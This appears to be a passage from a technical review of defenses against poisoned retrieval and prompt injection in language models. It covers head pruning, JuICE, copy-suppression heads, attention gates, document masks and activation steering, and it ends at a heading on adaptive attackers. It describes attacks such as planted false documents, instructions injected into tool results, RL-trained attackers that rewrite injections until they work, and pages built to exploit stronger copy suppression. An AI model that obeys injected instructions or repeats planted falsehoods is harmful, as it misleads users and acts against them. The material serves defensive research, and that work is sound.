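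The last token first receives information about the question's subject, "capital" and then "France". In the middle and late layers, it receives information from the false statement. When the model answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, but blocking attention to "France" in the same false sentence made "Paris" less probable. The model evidently recalls its own answer partly through the country's name in the planted text, so a defense that blocked attention to the whole passage would also block some of the recall.

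They also tried prompts with a true statement followed by a false one. GPT-2 XL then gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, mostly by copying it from the true statement instead of recalling it. If a RAG system retrieves one poisoned document along with accurate ones, weakening copying would therefore weaken the right answer too.

Jin and colleagues distinguished memory heads, which promote the remembered answer, from context heads, which promote the answer in the prompt. They estimated how sensitive each answer was to each head's output and selected the top 5% of heads for each answer, or 60 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200. Then they checked which word each head's output favored most. Memory heads favored the remembered answer more often, while context heads more often favored the answer in the prompt. On their account, the conflict arises when late heads of both kinds write to the same residual stream.

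### Pruning heads with PH3

The sensitivity estimate mixes a head's own effect with the effects of other heads, so Jin and colleagues developed a more careful method, PH3 (short for "Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing"). Path patching measures what one head contributes while the others stay fixed. To find how much a head promotes the answer in the prompt, the researchers

1. run the model on the original prompt and record the output of every head;
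2. run it on the same prompt with a placeholder in place of "Rome", and record the outputs again;
3. run it on the original prompt once more, with every head fixed at its output from step 1 except the head they are testing, which gets its output from step 2.

The head's context score is the resulting change in the lead of "Rome" over "Paris":

S_c = [p(Rome) − p(Paris)]_original − [p(Rome) − p(Paris)]_patched

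A positive score means the head uses the word "Rome" in the prompt to favor "Rome" as the answer. The memory score works the same way, except that the placeholder replaces "France" and the score measures how far "Paris" leads "Rome".

The scores measure only the gap between the two answers, so they can't distinguish a head that raises "Paris" from one that lowers "Rome". Some apparent memory heads could therefore be copy-suppression heads, as Ortu and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. The earlier check on which word each head favors suggests that at least some memory heads recall the answer, but Jin and colleagues did not look for copy suppression.

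PH3 then removes heads by setting c to 0. It removes the heads with the most negative memory scores to make the model rely on memory, and those with the most negative context scores to make it rely on the prompt. The researchers chose the share of heads to remove using 200 examples, and 5% usually worked well. A copy-suppression head would have a negative context score, since it lowers "Rome" when "Rome" is in the prompt. PH3's setting for favoring the prompt would therefore tend to remove such heads rather than strengthen them.

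On the questions about capitals, PH3 raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7% when it favored memory. When it favored the prompt, the average share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 50.3% to 88.8%. These averages cover eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. Simply telling the models to use their memory often had the opposite effect. In Llama 2 13B, it cut the share of remembered answers from 60.6% to 0.4%.

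Jin and colleagues chose the heads using only facts about capitals and then tested them on other facts, with uneven results. On questions about which continent a country is in, PH3 raised the share of remembered answers from 30.9% to 90.5% in Llama 2 7B, but only from 5.6% to 11.9% in Llama 2 13B. Their one test with actual retrieved passages used the setting that favors the prompt. Three models answered questions, each accompanied by five passages with at least one relevant, and PH3 raised the share of correct answers by an average of 4.8 percentage points. This shows that pruning heads can help a model use good documents, but the test did not measure whether it helps a model resist bad ones.

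Jin and colleagues suggest that PH3 could prevent prompt injection, but they did not test this, and all their false documents contained statements, not instructions. They also left open how pruning affects the model's other abilities. Path patching also holds the other heads fixed, so its scores leave out any self-repair that follows real pruning.

### Heads that change sides

A single false sentence is a poor substitute for a poisoned document, so Li, Chen and Tong (2025) added a harder test in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. In one example, the claim that LeBron James plays tennis is followed by several sentences praising his tennis career, and then by a question about which sport he plays. Llama 3 8B answered 78.7% of questions correctly with no false statement in the prompt, 11.0% after a false sentence and 0.4% after a false paragraph.

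Removing the same part of a model can help in one of these conditions and hurt in another. Li and colleagues removed the attention heads of one layer at a time in Gemma, a small Google model with 26 layers, and did the same with the feed-forward blocks. Nearly every removal made the right answer less probable when the prompt contained no false statement, but more probable when it contained a false paragraph. Removing a layer's attention heads helped in all three conditions for only six of the 26 layers.

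They then removed four heads in Gemma, one at a time. The table shows how each removal changed the probability of the false answer.

| Head removed | After a false sentence | After a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Li and colleagues call these the top four "context heads", a confusing name because they ranked the heads by how much removing them raised the false answer. After a single false sentence, all four heads normally suppress the false answer, as a copy-suppression head would. After a false paragraph, two of the four promote it. A defender who identified these two heads by testing with one-sentence contradictions, then strengthened them, might therefore help a poisoned document succeed. Li and colleagues did not test whether any of the four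 is a copy-suppression head, so it is unknown whether copy suppression itself reverses this way.

They explain the reversal with a toy model that has two layers of one head each. The toy model has to do two tasks: recall a fact about a subject, and copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The first head records, at each position, which token came just before. The second head uses this record to find the token to copy, but it also attends to the subject and recalls the fact. When a prompt calls for both, this one head promotes both answers, and the remembered one wins if

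exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

C₁ and C₂ set how much the head attends to the copied token and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it promotes each answer. For a simplified version, Li and colleagues proved that ordinary training can produce such a head. Multiplying the head's output by a positive number scales both answers' scores equally, so it would not change which answer scores higher.

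Removing several heads together can also help less than removing a few, even if removing each one helps on its own. Li and colleagues ranked Gemma's heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the right answer after a false paragraph, then removed several at once and tested the result on new questions. The probability was 0.03 with no heads removed, 0.12 with one and 0.24 with three, but fell to 0.14 with ten. Removing earlier heads changes the inputs to later ones, which may then no longer do what they did when the researchers scored them.

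### Running the model twice

Their method JuICE ("Just Run Twice") is meant to avoid both problems. The researchers first select heads using only four facts, each tested under three conditions: no false statement, a false sentence and a false paragraph. They strengthen or weaken one head at a time and score it by how much this raises the probability of the right answer. They discard a head if changing it lowers this probability in any condition. From the rest, they keep the five or ten best heads to strengthen and the same number to weaken.

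The model then processes every prompt twice. The first run is normal, except that the software saves the outputs of the selected heads. In the second run, it adds a multiple of each saved output to what the head now produces:

h → h + β h_saved

The number β is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. If the head's output were the same in both runs, this would amount to setting c to 1 + β.

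The toy model shows why the saved outputs help. If the first head is removed, the second can no longer find the token to copy and only recalls the fact. Removing both heads would therefore also delete the right answer. JuICE instead subtracts what the second head wrote in the first run, when it was mostly copying, and leaves the newly recalled fact in place.

JuICE closely resembles strengthening copy-suppression heads, because it strengthens some heads to defend a remembered answer. Li and colleagues allowed β values of up to 5, which would make a head's output roughly six times as large. But they selected the heads only by their effect on the right answer, so the strengthened heads might suppress the planted word, recall the right one, or affect the answer only through later parts of the model.

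The next table compares JuICE with PH3 and with a prompt that warns the model about the misleading passage and tells it to answer from memory. It gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact.

| Model | No false statement | False paragraph | With warning | With PH3 | With JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 78.1 | 0.2 | 10.5 | 42.4 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.5 | 0.2 | 19.8 | 54.5 | 83.0 |
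| Llama 3 8B | 78.7 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 39.2 | 84.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 77.0 | 1.8 | 25.4 | 62.3 | 66.5 |
| Phi-2 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 59.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.2 | 63.5 |

These gains are very large, and in three of the models JuICE raises accuracy to at least its level without the false statement. The researchers selected the heads using only capitals, so the method also carries over to unrelated facts. The warnings probably work less well here than they would in a chatbot, because all six models are base models, not yet trained to follow instructions.

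Much of JuICE's advantage over PH3 comes from how it chooses heads. When Li and colleagues used the same selection method but ran Llama 3 only once, accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 39.2% for PH3 and 84.7% for full JuICE. The extra run mattered more in Gemma, where it raised accuracy from 52.7% to 73.4%, but it requires the model to process every prompt twice. *Where Knowledge Collides*, a 2026 study of contradictory facts within a model's own memory, likewise found that intervening on selected heads worked better than intervening on whole layers.

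Some failures don't show up in the averages. With JuICE, Phi-2 named the right headquarters for only 2.1% of companies after a false paragraph, although the model had learned the headquarters of 36.2%. JuICE's accuracy after false paragraphs also fell when Li and colleagues drew the prompts at random from several paraphrases, from 84.7% to 70.7% in Llama 3 and by less in Gemma and Llama 2. An adaptive attacker could search for wording that defeats the method, which those paraphrases were not written to do. Neither the PH3 nor the JuICE experiments included such an attacker.

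The tests also favored JuICE in a more basic way, because any statement about the answer in the prompt was false, so relying on memory was always the right policy. Li and colleagues did test JuICE in the opposite direction, with accurate or authoritative contexts, and Gemma's average accuracy on five sets of tasks rose from 45.0% to 66.2%. But they selected different heads for those tests, and someone had to decide beforehand which direction to use. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) criticizes methods for resolving knowledge conflicts in general for requiring this decision, because a system that answers real questions has no advance information about whether its documents are right.

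### Silencing copying heads does not supply an answer

PH3 and JuICE work with facts that the model usually knows. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested what happens when the model has no remembered answer and must work one out from the prompt. Their prompts define made-up word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many, and give some examples. The model must then form a word for many big things. Applying the definitions to the made-up word "wug" gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the most similar example gives "wug-or-um". They measured the preference as

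m = log p(correct) − log p(copied)

so a negative m means that the model prefers to copy. Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one and three were in between. Size did not determine this: Pythia 12B copied, while Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

Yang and colleagues then silenced the five heads that most strongly promoted the copied answer. This raised m by 0.7 to 2.0 in Pythia 1.4B, Qwen3-1.7B and some partly trained versions of OLMo-2-7B, which means the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the copied answer's grew about two to seven times. But the models that had favored the copied answer still favored it. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the five heads had no more effect than silencing random ones.

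Preventing every head from attending from the answer to the misleading ending worked much better. It raised m in Pythia 2.8B from −2.1 to +2.6, which reversed the preference. The copying therefore seems to involve many more than five heads, which counts against any defense that changes only a few. To block attention instead, a defender would have to know which words to block.

Training the heads not to copy was no more successful. Yang and colleagues further trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, while penalizing ten copying heads for attending to the misleading ending. Those heads' attention to it fell from about 0.3 to less than 0.01, but the model still slightly favored the copied answer and never produced the correct word when generating text.

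For poisoned retrieval, this suggests that weakening copying can help when a model has already stored the right answer. It helps much less when the model has no stored information about the subject, as was presumably the case with the BBC reporter's hot dog article. Something other than silencing or pruning would then have to make the model answer that it doesn't know.

Weakening copying also impairs copying that the model should do. In Pythia 2.8B, Yang and colleagues took the 16 heads that respond most strongly to repeated sequences and replaced their outputs with those from other prompts. The share of correct words rose only from 5% to 11% for new combinations, and fell from 81% to 56% for combinations that the model could properly copy from the examples.

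They also tried strengthening selected heads by multiplying their outputs. In 13 models, this did no better than strengthening 19 random sets of heads from the same layers.

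## What strengthening copy suppression would do

No published experiment appears to have strengthened copy-suppression heads in a model that reads poisoned documents. The two closest experiments are Dahiya and Blondin's head transplant and Li and colleagues' JuICE. Dahiya and Blondin tested their transplant only on sentences about two people, and Li and colleagues strengthened heads that may or may not suppress copying. Any prediction about a real RAG system is therefore an inference from how the circuit works.

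### An illustrative calculation

Take the chatbot that has retrieved the passage about Tim Cook and is about to name OpenAI's CEO. Suppose the logit of "Tim" is 2.0 higher than the logit of "Sam", which makes "Tim" about 7.4 times as probable. Suppose also that a copy-suppression head has already taken 0.5 off this lead. (All these numbers are invented.) If we multiply the head's output by c, it takes off 0.5c instead, and the lead becomes

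2.0 − 0.5(c − 1)

The lead reaches zero at c = 5, and above that the chatbot answers "Sam".

Now suppose OpenAI really has replaced its CEO since the model's training, and the retrieved passage is an accurate news report. The new name leads the outdated one by 1.5 logits after the head has again subtracted 0.5. Scaling the head's effect by c changes the lead to 1.5 − 0.5(c − 1), which reaches zero at c = 4.

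| c | Lead of the planted answer | Lead of the accurate update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

At c = 4.5 the chatbot rejects the accurate report and still repeats the lie. With these numbers, every setting strong enough to make the chatbot reject the lie also makes it reject the report.

The answer flips at c = 1 + L/s, where L is the lead and s is what the head normally subtracts. An accurate report with a lead of 3.0 would survive until c = 7, so any setting between 5 and 7 would work. But a defender can't count on the accurate report having the larger lead, because the attacker writes the planted passage to be as convincing as possible, while an accurate source may mention the fact only in passing. All 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested gave a false answer more often when the prompt elaborated on it.

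L10H7 suppresses a word more when the model copies it more strongly, but this doesn't help distinguish convincing lies from convincing truths. If the head always subtracted a quarter of the lead, for example, every copied answer would flip at c = 5, whether it was true or false.

The underlying problem is that copy suppression does not depend on who wrote a passage. The head attends to a word because the word appears earlier in the text and the model is predicting it. McDougall and colleagues could not explain all of L10H7's attention, so it may be somewhat sensitive to the source. That would be surprising, because GPT-2's training text had no labels showing which passages to trust.

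A large c would also affect everything else the model writes. A normal reply to a question about OpenAI contains the word "OpenAI", which the head would suppress several times as strongly. L10H7 already worsens almost as many predictions as it improves. Multiplying its output would enlarge both effects, along with whatever the head does besides copy suppression.

The required c could be very large in bigger models. With the suppression that Gupta and colleagues measured, a planted answer that leads by 2.0 logits would lose its lead at about c = 2.8 in Pythia 410M and at c = 11 in Pythia 12B.

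### When other heads ease off

The formula assumes that raising c doesn't change what the rest of the model does. But in GPT-2 Small, L11H10 would subtract less as L10H7 subtracted more, so the effect would be smaller than the formula predicts.

This probably delays the flip without preventing it, because L11H10 can restore only the logits it was subtracting. If it was subtracting 0.3 logits, the flip moves from c = 5 to c = 5.6. A defender could also scale the outputs of both heads. L11H10 is in the last layer, so no attention head comes after it.

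Strengthening copy suppression would probably not trigger backup heads, which raise the logit of a word when other heads copy it less. Backup heads seem to respond to something other than the prediction itself. McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that represents the predicted name from the signal that backup heads receive from the name movers and L10H7, and most of the backup heads still contributed about as much as before. Copy suppression mainly subtracts along that same direction.

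This is less certain for other models. The suppressing head that Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia 160M is in the ninth of 12 layers, so heads in the three later layers could react to a change in its output.

### Longer answers and paraphrases

Copy suppression acts on one token at a time, but "Tim Cook" is at least two tokens, and the chatbot can refer to him in many ways. If the head suppresses "Tim", the chatbot might answer "Apple's chief executive" instead.

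Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, give some reason to expect this. They looked for heads that copy whole words in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To test a head, they ran the model on a prompt in which a word such as "waxwing" (tokens "w", "ax" and "wing") was due to be repeated, and inserted the head's output into a run on a prompt without the word. They then measured whether "ax" became more probable as the token after next. A head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has written "w" is presumably carrying the whole word. These heads overlapped little with those that copy token by token.

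When Feucht and colleagues ablated the token-copying heads in Llama 2 7B, the model could no longer repeat random tokens but could still repeat English words and translate them. With 32 of these heads ablated, it paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied exactly. Llama 3 8B, with its copying heads ablated, rewrote a Python loop as shorter code that did the same thing. Ablating copying heads is different from strengthening suppression heads, but both make the exact words less probable and may leave the meaning intact.

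L10H7 suppresses close variants of a word, and when it attends to "keley", the second half of "Berkeley" in one tokenization, it suppresses the whole word. A synonym, description or translation would not be suppressed. The defense is most promising for a system that must reply with a short name or date, which is hard to paraphrase. The first token of such a reply usually decides between the two answers, so suppressing a token such as "Tim" may be enough.

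Even then, if the chatbot still writes "Tim", the head will suppress "Cook", and the reply might end with some other surname. A test that only searches for "Tim Cook" would count this as a successful defense.

### Limiting suppression to untrusted text

A suppressed word may also occur in text that the defender trusts. If a user asks, "Is OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman or Tim Cook?", both names are in the question, so a strengthened head would suppress whichever one the model was about to give.

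The natural reply is to strengthen suppression only for untrusted text. The software that assembles the prompt knows where each retrieved document begins and ends, so it can mark those positions. The head's output is a sum over positions, so the defender can multiply just the part that comes from the marked ones:

h_i = Σ_trusted a_ij W_OV x_j + c Σ_untrusted a_ij W_OV x_j

Suppose three quarters of the head's attention to "Tim" goes to the question and one quarter to the planted passage. If both places contribute in proportion to the attention they receive, c = 5 only doubles the total suppression of "Tim". "Sam" occurs only in the question, so it gets no extra suppression.

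This would be an improvement, but it would not solve the problem of the accurate news report. In an ordinary RAG system, all retrieved documents come from the same collection and would carry the same mark. The defender needs to separate good documents from bad ones, but the marks only separate the user's text from the documents.

Stronger copy suppression would also give attackers a new way to steer the chatbot away from the right answer. They could plant a page that repeats that answer many times, in the hope that the extra suppression outweighs the extra copying. If the chatbot reasons in writing before it replies, "Tim Cook" may first appear in that reasoning. The model could then copy the name into its final answer from its own text, which the software would normally treat as trusted.

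Nobody appears to have tested span-limited copy suppression. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *The Intrusion Pathway*, where they blocked selected heads from reading marked text. The text was harmless but irrelevant, such as a sentence about computers before a question about the capital of Germany. In each model they chose about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, that attended to the irrelevant text while giving less support to the right answer. They excluded heads the model needs to read useful context.

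Blocking attention does two things at once. Let P be the part of a head's output that comes from the marked text, U the rest, and a the share of attention that goes to the marked text. The head's output changes from P + U to

U / (1 − a)

because the softmax hands the blocked attention to the remaining positions. With a = 0.2, the head loses P and its other contributions grow by a quarter.

Across four sets of questions and four models, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the irrelevant text. Blocking the top 20 heads, including some that the model also uses for helpful context, recovered only 31%. Kukreja and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, and their method requires someone to mark the text.

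One of their findings counts against copy suppression in particular. The chosen heads copied words from the irrelevant text, but the copied material hardly lowered the logit of the right answer. That logit fell mainly because the same heads contributed less from the question. A copy-suppression head that lowers the copied word's logit would not restore this lost contribution. Interventions on the copying heads also failed to reliably separate harmful context from helpful context.

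### Orders that the model obeys

The email assistant can hide an important message without repeating the attacker's words, so copy suppression could leave its decision unchanged. However, agents sometimes quote an injected order before acting on it, and in those cases there would be copying to suppress.

Strengthening copy suppression might disrupt the many harmful actions that need an exact string from the attacker, but it might also disrupt honest tasks that need the same kind of copying. An agent can't send money to the attacker's account without copying the account number, and a strengthened head might garble it. But in one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the amount and account number are in the file that the agent has to read. Even suppression limited to untrusted text would interfere with that payment just as much as with the attacker's.

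Controlling which heads can attend to untrusted text makes more sense as a defense against planted instructions than penalizing output words. Some heads could still attend to an account number in that text while others lose access to the instruction.

### Learned attention gates

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a defense of this kind. They give every head its own set of gates, and training sets how far each gate closes. They mention copy suppression as an example of how heads specialize, but they do not look for copy-suppression heads or strengthen them.

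Software first labels every token as trusted, untrusted or template. The user's messages, the system's instructions and the model's own output are trusted, text that comes back from tools is untrusted, and the template tokens are the markers between turns. Each head has a 3 × 3 table of numbers g, one for every combination of a reading token's label and the label of the token it reads. The attention weights become

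a_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d + log σ(g_ij))

where g_ij is the table entry for the labels of tokens i and j, and σ squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1. Adding log σ(g) to a score multiplies that token's weight by σ(g) before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a head attends equally to the user's request and an injected order. With a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request gets 91% of the attention and the order 9%.

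Training changes only the gates. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so there are 46,080 numbers to learn, compared with 349 million for SecAlign, a leading defense that fine-tunes the model. Each training example pairs a user's instruction with a different instruction in the untrusted text, and includes one reply that follows the user and one that follows the injection. Training makes the reply that follows the user more probable relative to the other. All gates start out equal, which leaves the model's behavior unchanged before training.

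The next table gives results, as percentages, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a similar benchmark with shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. GPT-OSS-20B is a smaller open model from OpenAI.

| Model and benchmark | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, gates | Benign utility, no defense | Benign utility, gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 23.1 | 0.9 | 53.7 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDyn | 18.5 | 1.4 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
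| GPT-OSS-20B, AgentDojo | 23.8 | 1.1 | 66.3 | 63.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AgentDyn | 38.2 | 0.9 | 58.3 | 41.7 |

The gates reduced utility slightly on AgentDojo but much more on AgentDyn, where Llama solved about half as many tasks as before. Training with a smaller step size makes the gates milder. In GPT-OSS-20B, this kept AgentDyn utility at 55.0%, but 8.9% of attacks succeeded. Llama had higher utility with SecAlign than with the gates on both benchmarks, but slightly more attacks succeeded.

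SecAlign did much worse than gates on ordinary questions that came with worked examples. With five examples in the prompt, Llama's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was 56.3% with neither defense, 54.8% with gates and 16.1% with SecAlign. The SecAlign model often answered one of the examples instead of the actual question. Training gates changes very few numbers, which seems to make the model less likely to learn unwanted behavior.

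Shilov and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers. In RL-Hammer, a small language model learns by trial and error to rewrite injected instructions until they work on a particular target. The best of these attackers succeeded 97% of the time against undefended GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against SecAlign and 10% against the gates. For Llama, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. The success rates against the gates may be too low, because the attacker trained against them had few successes to learn from, and one trained against SecAlign did better.

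Attackers with access to the model's weights did much better. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, improve such an attack against the gates over 50 rounds. On GPT-OSS-20B, the attack needed roughly three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against the gated model as against the undefended one. On Llama, it succeeded in 12 of 20 cases with no defense, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with the gates.

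Shilov and colleagues replaced the learned gates in GPT-OSS-20B with a single setting for all heads. Cutting the weight of untrusted text to about a quarter left attack success on AgentDojo at 11.1%. Cutting it to about a tenth lowered attack success to 1.5%, but the agent then completed only 50.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 59.6% with the learned gates. The best setting evidently differs between heads, so a defender who scaled all copy-suppression heads by the same multiplier might have the same problem.

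Most of the learned gates shift attention away from untrusted text, but a minority shift it toward that text. To test the minority's effect, Shilov and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarize emails and flag any injected instructions. The undefended model flagged 11.0% of them. With only the minority switched on, it flagged 28.2%, and with all gates on, it flagged 3.1%. The full defense makes the model less likely to obey an injection and also less likely to tell the user about it.

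It is unknown whether that minority includes any copy-suppression heads. If the gates closed such a head off from untrusted text, it would do less to suppress words copied from that text, which is the opposite of what this section's calculation assumes.

All of these tests used planted commands. The training examples teach the model to treat untrusted text as information and ignore any commands in it, but a passage saying that Tim Cook runs OpenAI contains no command to ignore. The gates might happen to weaken the passage's influence, but nothing in their training rewards that.

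### Keeping retrieved documents apart

Sparse Document Attention RAG, the attention-mask defense from Dekel and colleagues, does address planted answers. It needs no trust labels, because it treats all retrieved documents alike. A token at position r can attend to a token at position c, at or before r, only if one of these conditions holds:

- c is in the instructions before the documents;
- r is in the question or the answer;
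- r and c are in the same document.

The software blocks all other attention in every head and layer.

The table shows the effect on Llama 8B for three standard sets of questions. Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent, first with ordinary attention and then with the mask.

| Planted documents | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 68 → 41 | 47 → 20 | 41 → 17 |
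| 1 of 10 | 66 → 28 | 41 → 11 | 36 → 10 |
| 2 of 5 | 77 → 63 | 62 → 46 | 52 → 39 |
| 2 of 10 | 77 → 50 | 55 → 27 | 47 → 24 |
| 3 of 10 | 82 → 67 | 66 → 49 | 55 → 43 |

The mask works well against a single planted document but much less well against several, probably because the answer tokens can still attend to every planted document, and each one repeats the same false claim.

Accuracy improved less than you would expect from these figures. With one planted document among five, it rose from 54% to 69% on TriviaQA but only from 33% to 37% on Natural Questions. The model often avoided the attacker's answer but gave a different wrong one.

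Dekel and colleagues also combined the mask with RAGDefender, which filters out suspicious documents before the model sees them. RAGDefender relies on planted documents resembling one another, so it hardly helped against one planted document among five. Against three planted documents among ten, RAGDefender alone lowered attack success on HotpotQA to 38%, and adding the mask lowered it further, to 26%.

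The explanation for the mask's success is less convincing than the results. Dekel and colleagues argue that ordinary attention lets a planted document corrupt the model's representation of clean ones. But in their main tests with one planted document, that document came last, and earlier documents can't attend to later ones, so it couldn't have corrupted them. They also tried putting it first, where it could influence all the others. With Qwen 7B and the BM25 retriever, the mask cut attack success from 60% to 41% when the planted document came first, and from 60% to 46% when it came last. Preventing corruption of the clean documents can therefore explain only part of the benefit. The planted document may also become less persuasive when it can't draw on the clean ones.

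They tried two adaptive attacks on Natural Questions. In one, they gave GPT-4o the clean documents and had it write a planted document that could overlap with them. In the other, they gave it the defended model's answer and had it revise the planted document. Both attacks succeeded about 17% to 18% of the time with five documents, no better than the ordinary attack. However, these attacks only rewrote text and did not search for wording that defeats the mask.

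The mask lowers accuracy when there is no attack, because the models learned to read documents with ordinary attention. On HotpotQA questions with only accurate, relevant documents, accuracy fell from 78% to 71% in Llama and by 3 to 6 percentage points in the two other models. Brief fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than reversed the loss, raising Llama to 92%. That comparison is biased toward the mask, since the examples came from HotpotQA and the model with ordinary attention was not fine-tuned.

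## Steering models away from injected instructions

The learned gates and the document mask limit which text a model can attend to, while activation steering changes the residual stream at the positions of that text. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) looks for a direction in the residual stream that makes a model treat retrieved text as an instruction, then subtracts it from the activations for everything an agent's tools return. The method doesn't use copy-suppression heads, but its main failure involves copying. The agent quotes an injected sentence in its own reasoning and then acts on it.

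### Finding a direction

An agent obeys some injected orders and ignores others, often because of small differences in wording. Russinovich uses this variation by embedding orders in otherwise identical tool results and varying the authority they claim, their phrasing, the action they request, and whether the surrounding context really gives them authority. For GPT-OSS-20B this produced 576 episodes. In each one he averages the residual stream over the tokens of the injected order and subtracts the average of comparable episodes, so that the subject of the task can't influence the result.

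The candidate direction at each layer is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

d = (μ_followed − μ_resisted) / ‖μ_followed − μ_resisted‖

Russinovich then ranks the candidates using two checks. Directions computed from separate parts of the data should point roughly the same way, with a cosine similarity of about 0.70 or more. A direction should also separate the two kinds of episode, with an AUROC of about 0.65 or more, at a level of claimed authority that was left out when computing it. These thresholds are only rough guides. Although the direction for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest of his five models at about 106 billion parameters, scored 0.31 to 0.33 on the first check, he kept it because it passed the later causal test.

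To pass the causal test, the direction must lower the rate at which the model obeys injected orders when subtracted and raise it when added. Adding it raised the rate from 13.5% to 55.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 61.5% to 82.7% in GLM-4.5-Air. Gemma-4-31B obeyed every order in this test without steering, so its rate could not rise. Russinovich also rejects settings that lower the attack success rate only because the agent stops calling tools.

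### Subtracting it from every tool result

The edit happens during prefill, the stage in which the model processes its input before writing anything. At a few chosen layers, the software replaces the residual stream h at every token of a tool result with

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

σ is the standard deviation of the fitting data along d, and α sets the strength of the edit. Dividing by the new length and multiplying by the old one keeps the length of h unchanged, so the edit only rotates it. In GPT-OSS-20B, α is about 8 and the edit applies to layers 12, 16 and 20.

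As an invented example, suppose h has a component of 6 along d and 8 in some other direction, so its length is 10, and ασ is 4. Subtracting gives components of 2 and 8, and rescaling to length 10 gives about 2.4 and 9.7. An ordinary token with components 0 and 10 also changes, to about −3.7 and 9.3. The defense applies the same subtraction to both tokens, so an attacker has no detector to fool, but every harmless document is altered too.

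The head formula from the first section gives a rough idea of what happens next. If we ignore the rescaling and assume that attention stays the same, the output of a later head at position i changes by

−A_i W_OV (ασd)

where A_i is the share of its attention that goes to tool results. A head that ignores tool results is unaffected, and one that reads mostly from them changes a lot. *What Drives Representation Steering* (2026) offers some support for keeping attention fixed here. It traced how steering makes three models refuse requests and found that the steering acted mainly through the heads' values and the feed-forward blocks, and hardly at all through queries and keys. If the same is true of CounterSteer, the heads still look at the injected order but pick up something different from it. That is an inference from a different behavior, and the refusal study did not steer tool results.

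### Results on agent tasks

Russinovich tested the defense on a fixed set of 180 AgentDojo cases. The table gives attack success rates, and benign utility relative to the same model without the defense.

| Model | Compromised, no defense (%) | Compromised, CounterSteer (%) | Benign utility (% of undefended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.5 | 7.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9 | 7.2 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9 | 0.6 | 92.9 |
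| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2 | 5.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |

The 100% for Llama means little, since it solved only about a quarter of the tasks to begin with. The 94.4% for GPT-OSS-20B includes a correction for unusual space and dash characters, which the model often writes and AgentDojo's checker marks as wrong. The correction matters because steering changes which replies contain these characters. Without it, the figure is 85.2%.

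All 14 attacks that still worked on GPT-OSS-20B came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. In the remaining cases, compromises fell from 55 of 141 to none. Russinovich treats attacks through such files as a different problem, because obeying the file is arguably what the user asked for. He decided to separate these cases only after seeing which attacks survived, although his rule for separating them depends only on the user's request.

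On AgentDojo, the undefended attack success rate for GPT-OSS-20B is about twice what Shilov and colleagues measured, so their gates are hard to compare with CounterSteer. On AgentDyn, the undefended rates nearly match (38.2% and 39.3%). CounterSteer let 3.1% of attacks through and kept about 90% of benign utility. The full gates let 0.9% through and kept 72%, while the milder gates let 8.9% through and kept 94%. The two defenses seem to offer a similar trade-off between security and utility.

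Steering does more harm when agents have to reason about what they retrieve, as they often do. When Russinovich put multiple-choice questions inside tool results, steering lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 81.0% to 70.2%. Accuracy fell only when the right answer was not the first option. About half of the loss came from poor comparison of the later options, and the rest came from replies in which the model kept quoting the question until it ran out of space. Steering also lowered the score on a test of following detailed formatting instructions from 67.2% to 52.0%, but it did not affect performance on arithmetic word problems.

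Much of the drop in benign utility probably comes from the size of the change. Changes of the same size in two random directions reduced benign utility on AgentDojo by 22 and 27 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for the fitted direction in the same early run. Multiplying a head's output several times could do similar damage, even if it is the right head.

### Attackers who know about the defense

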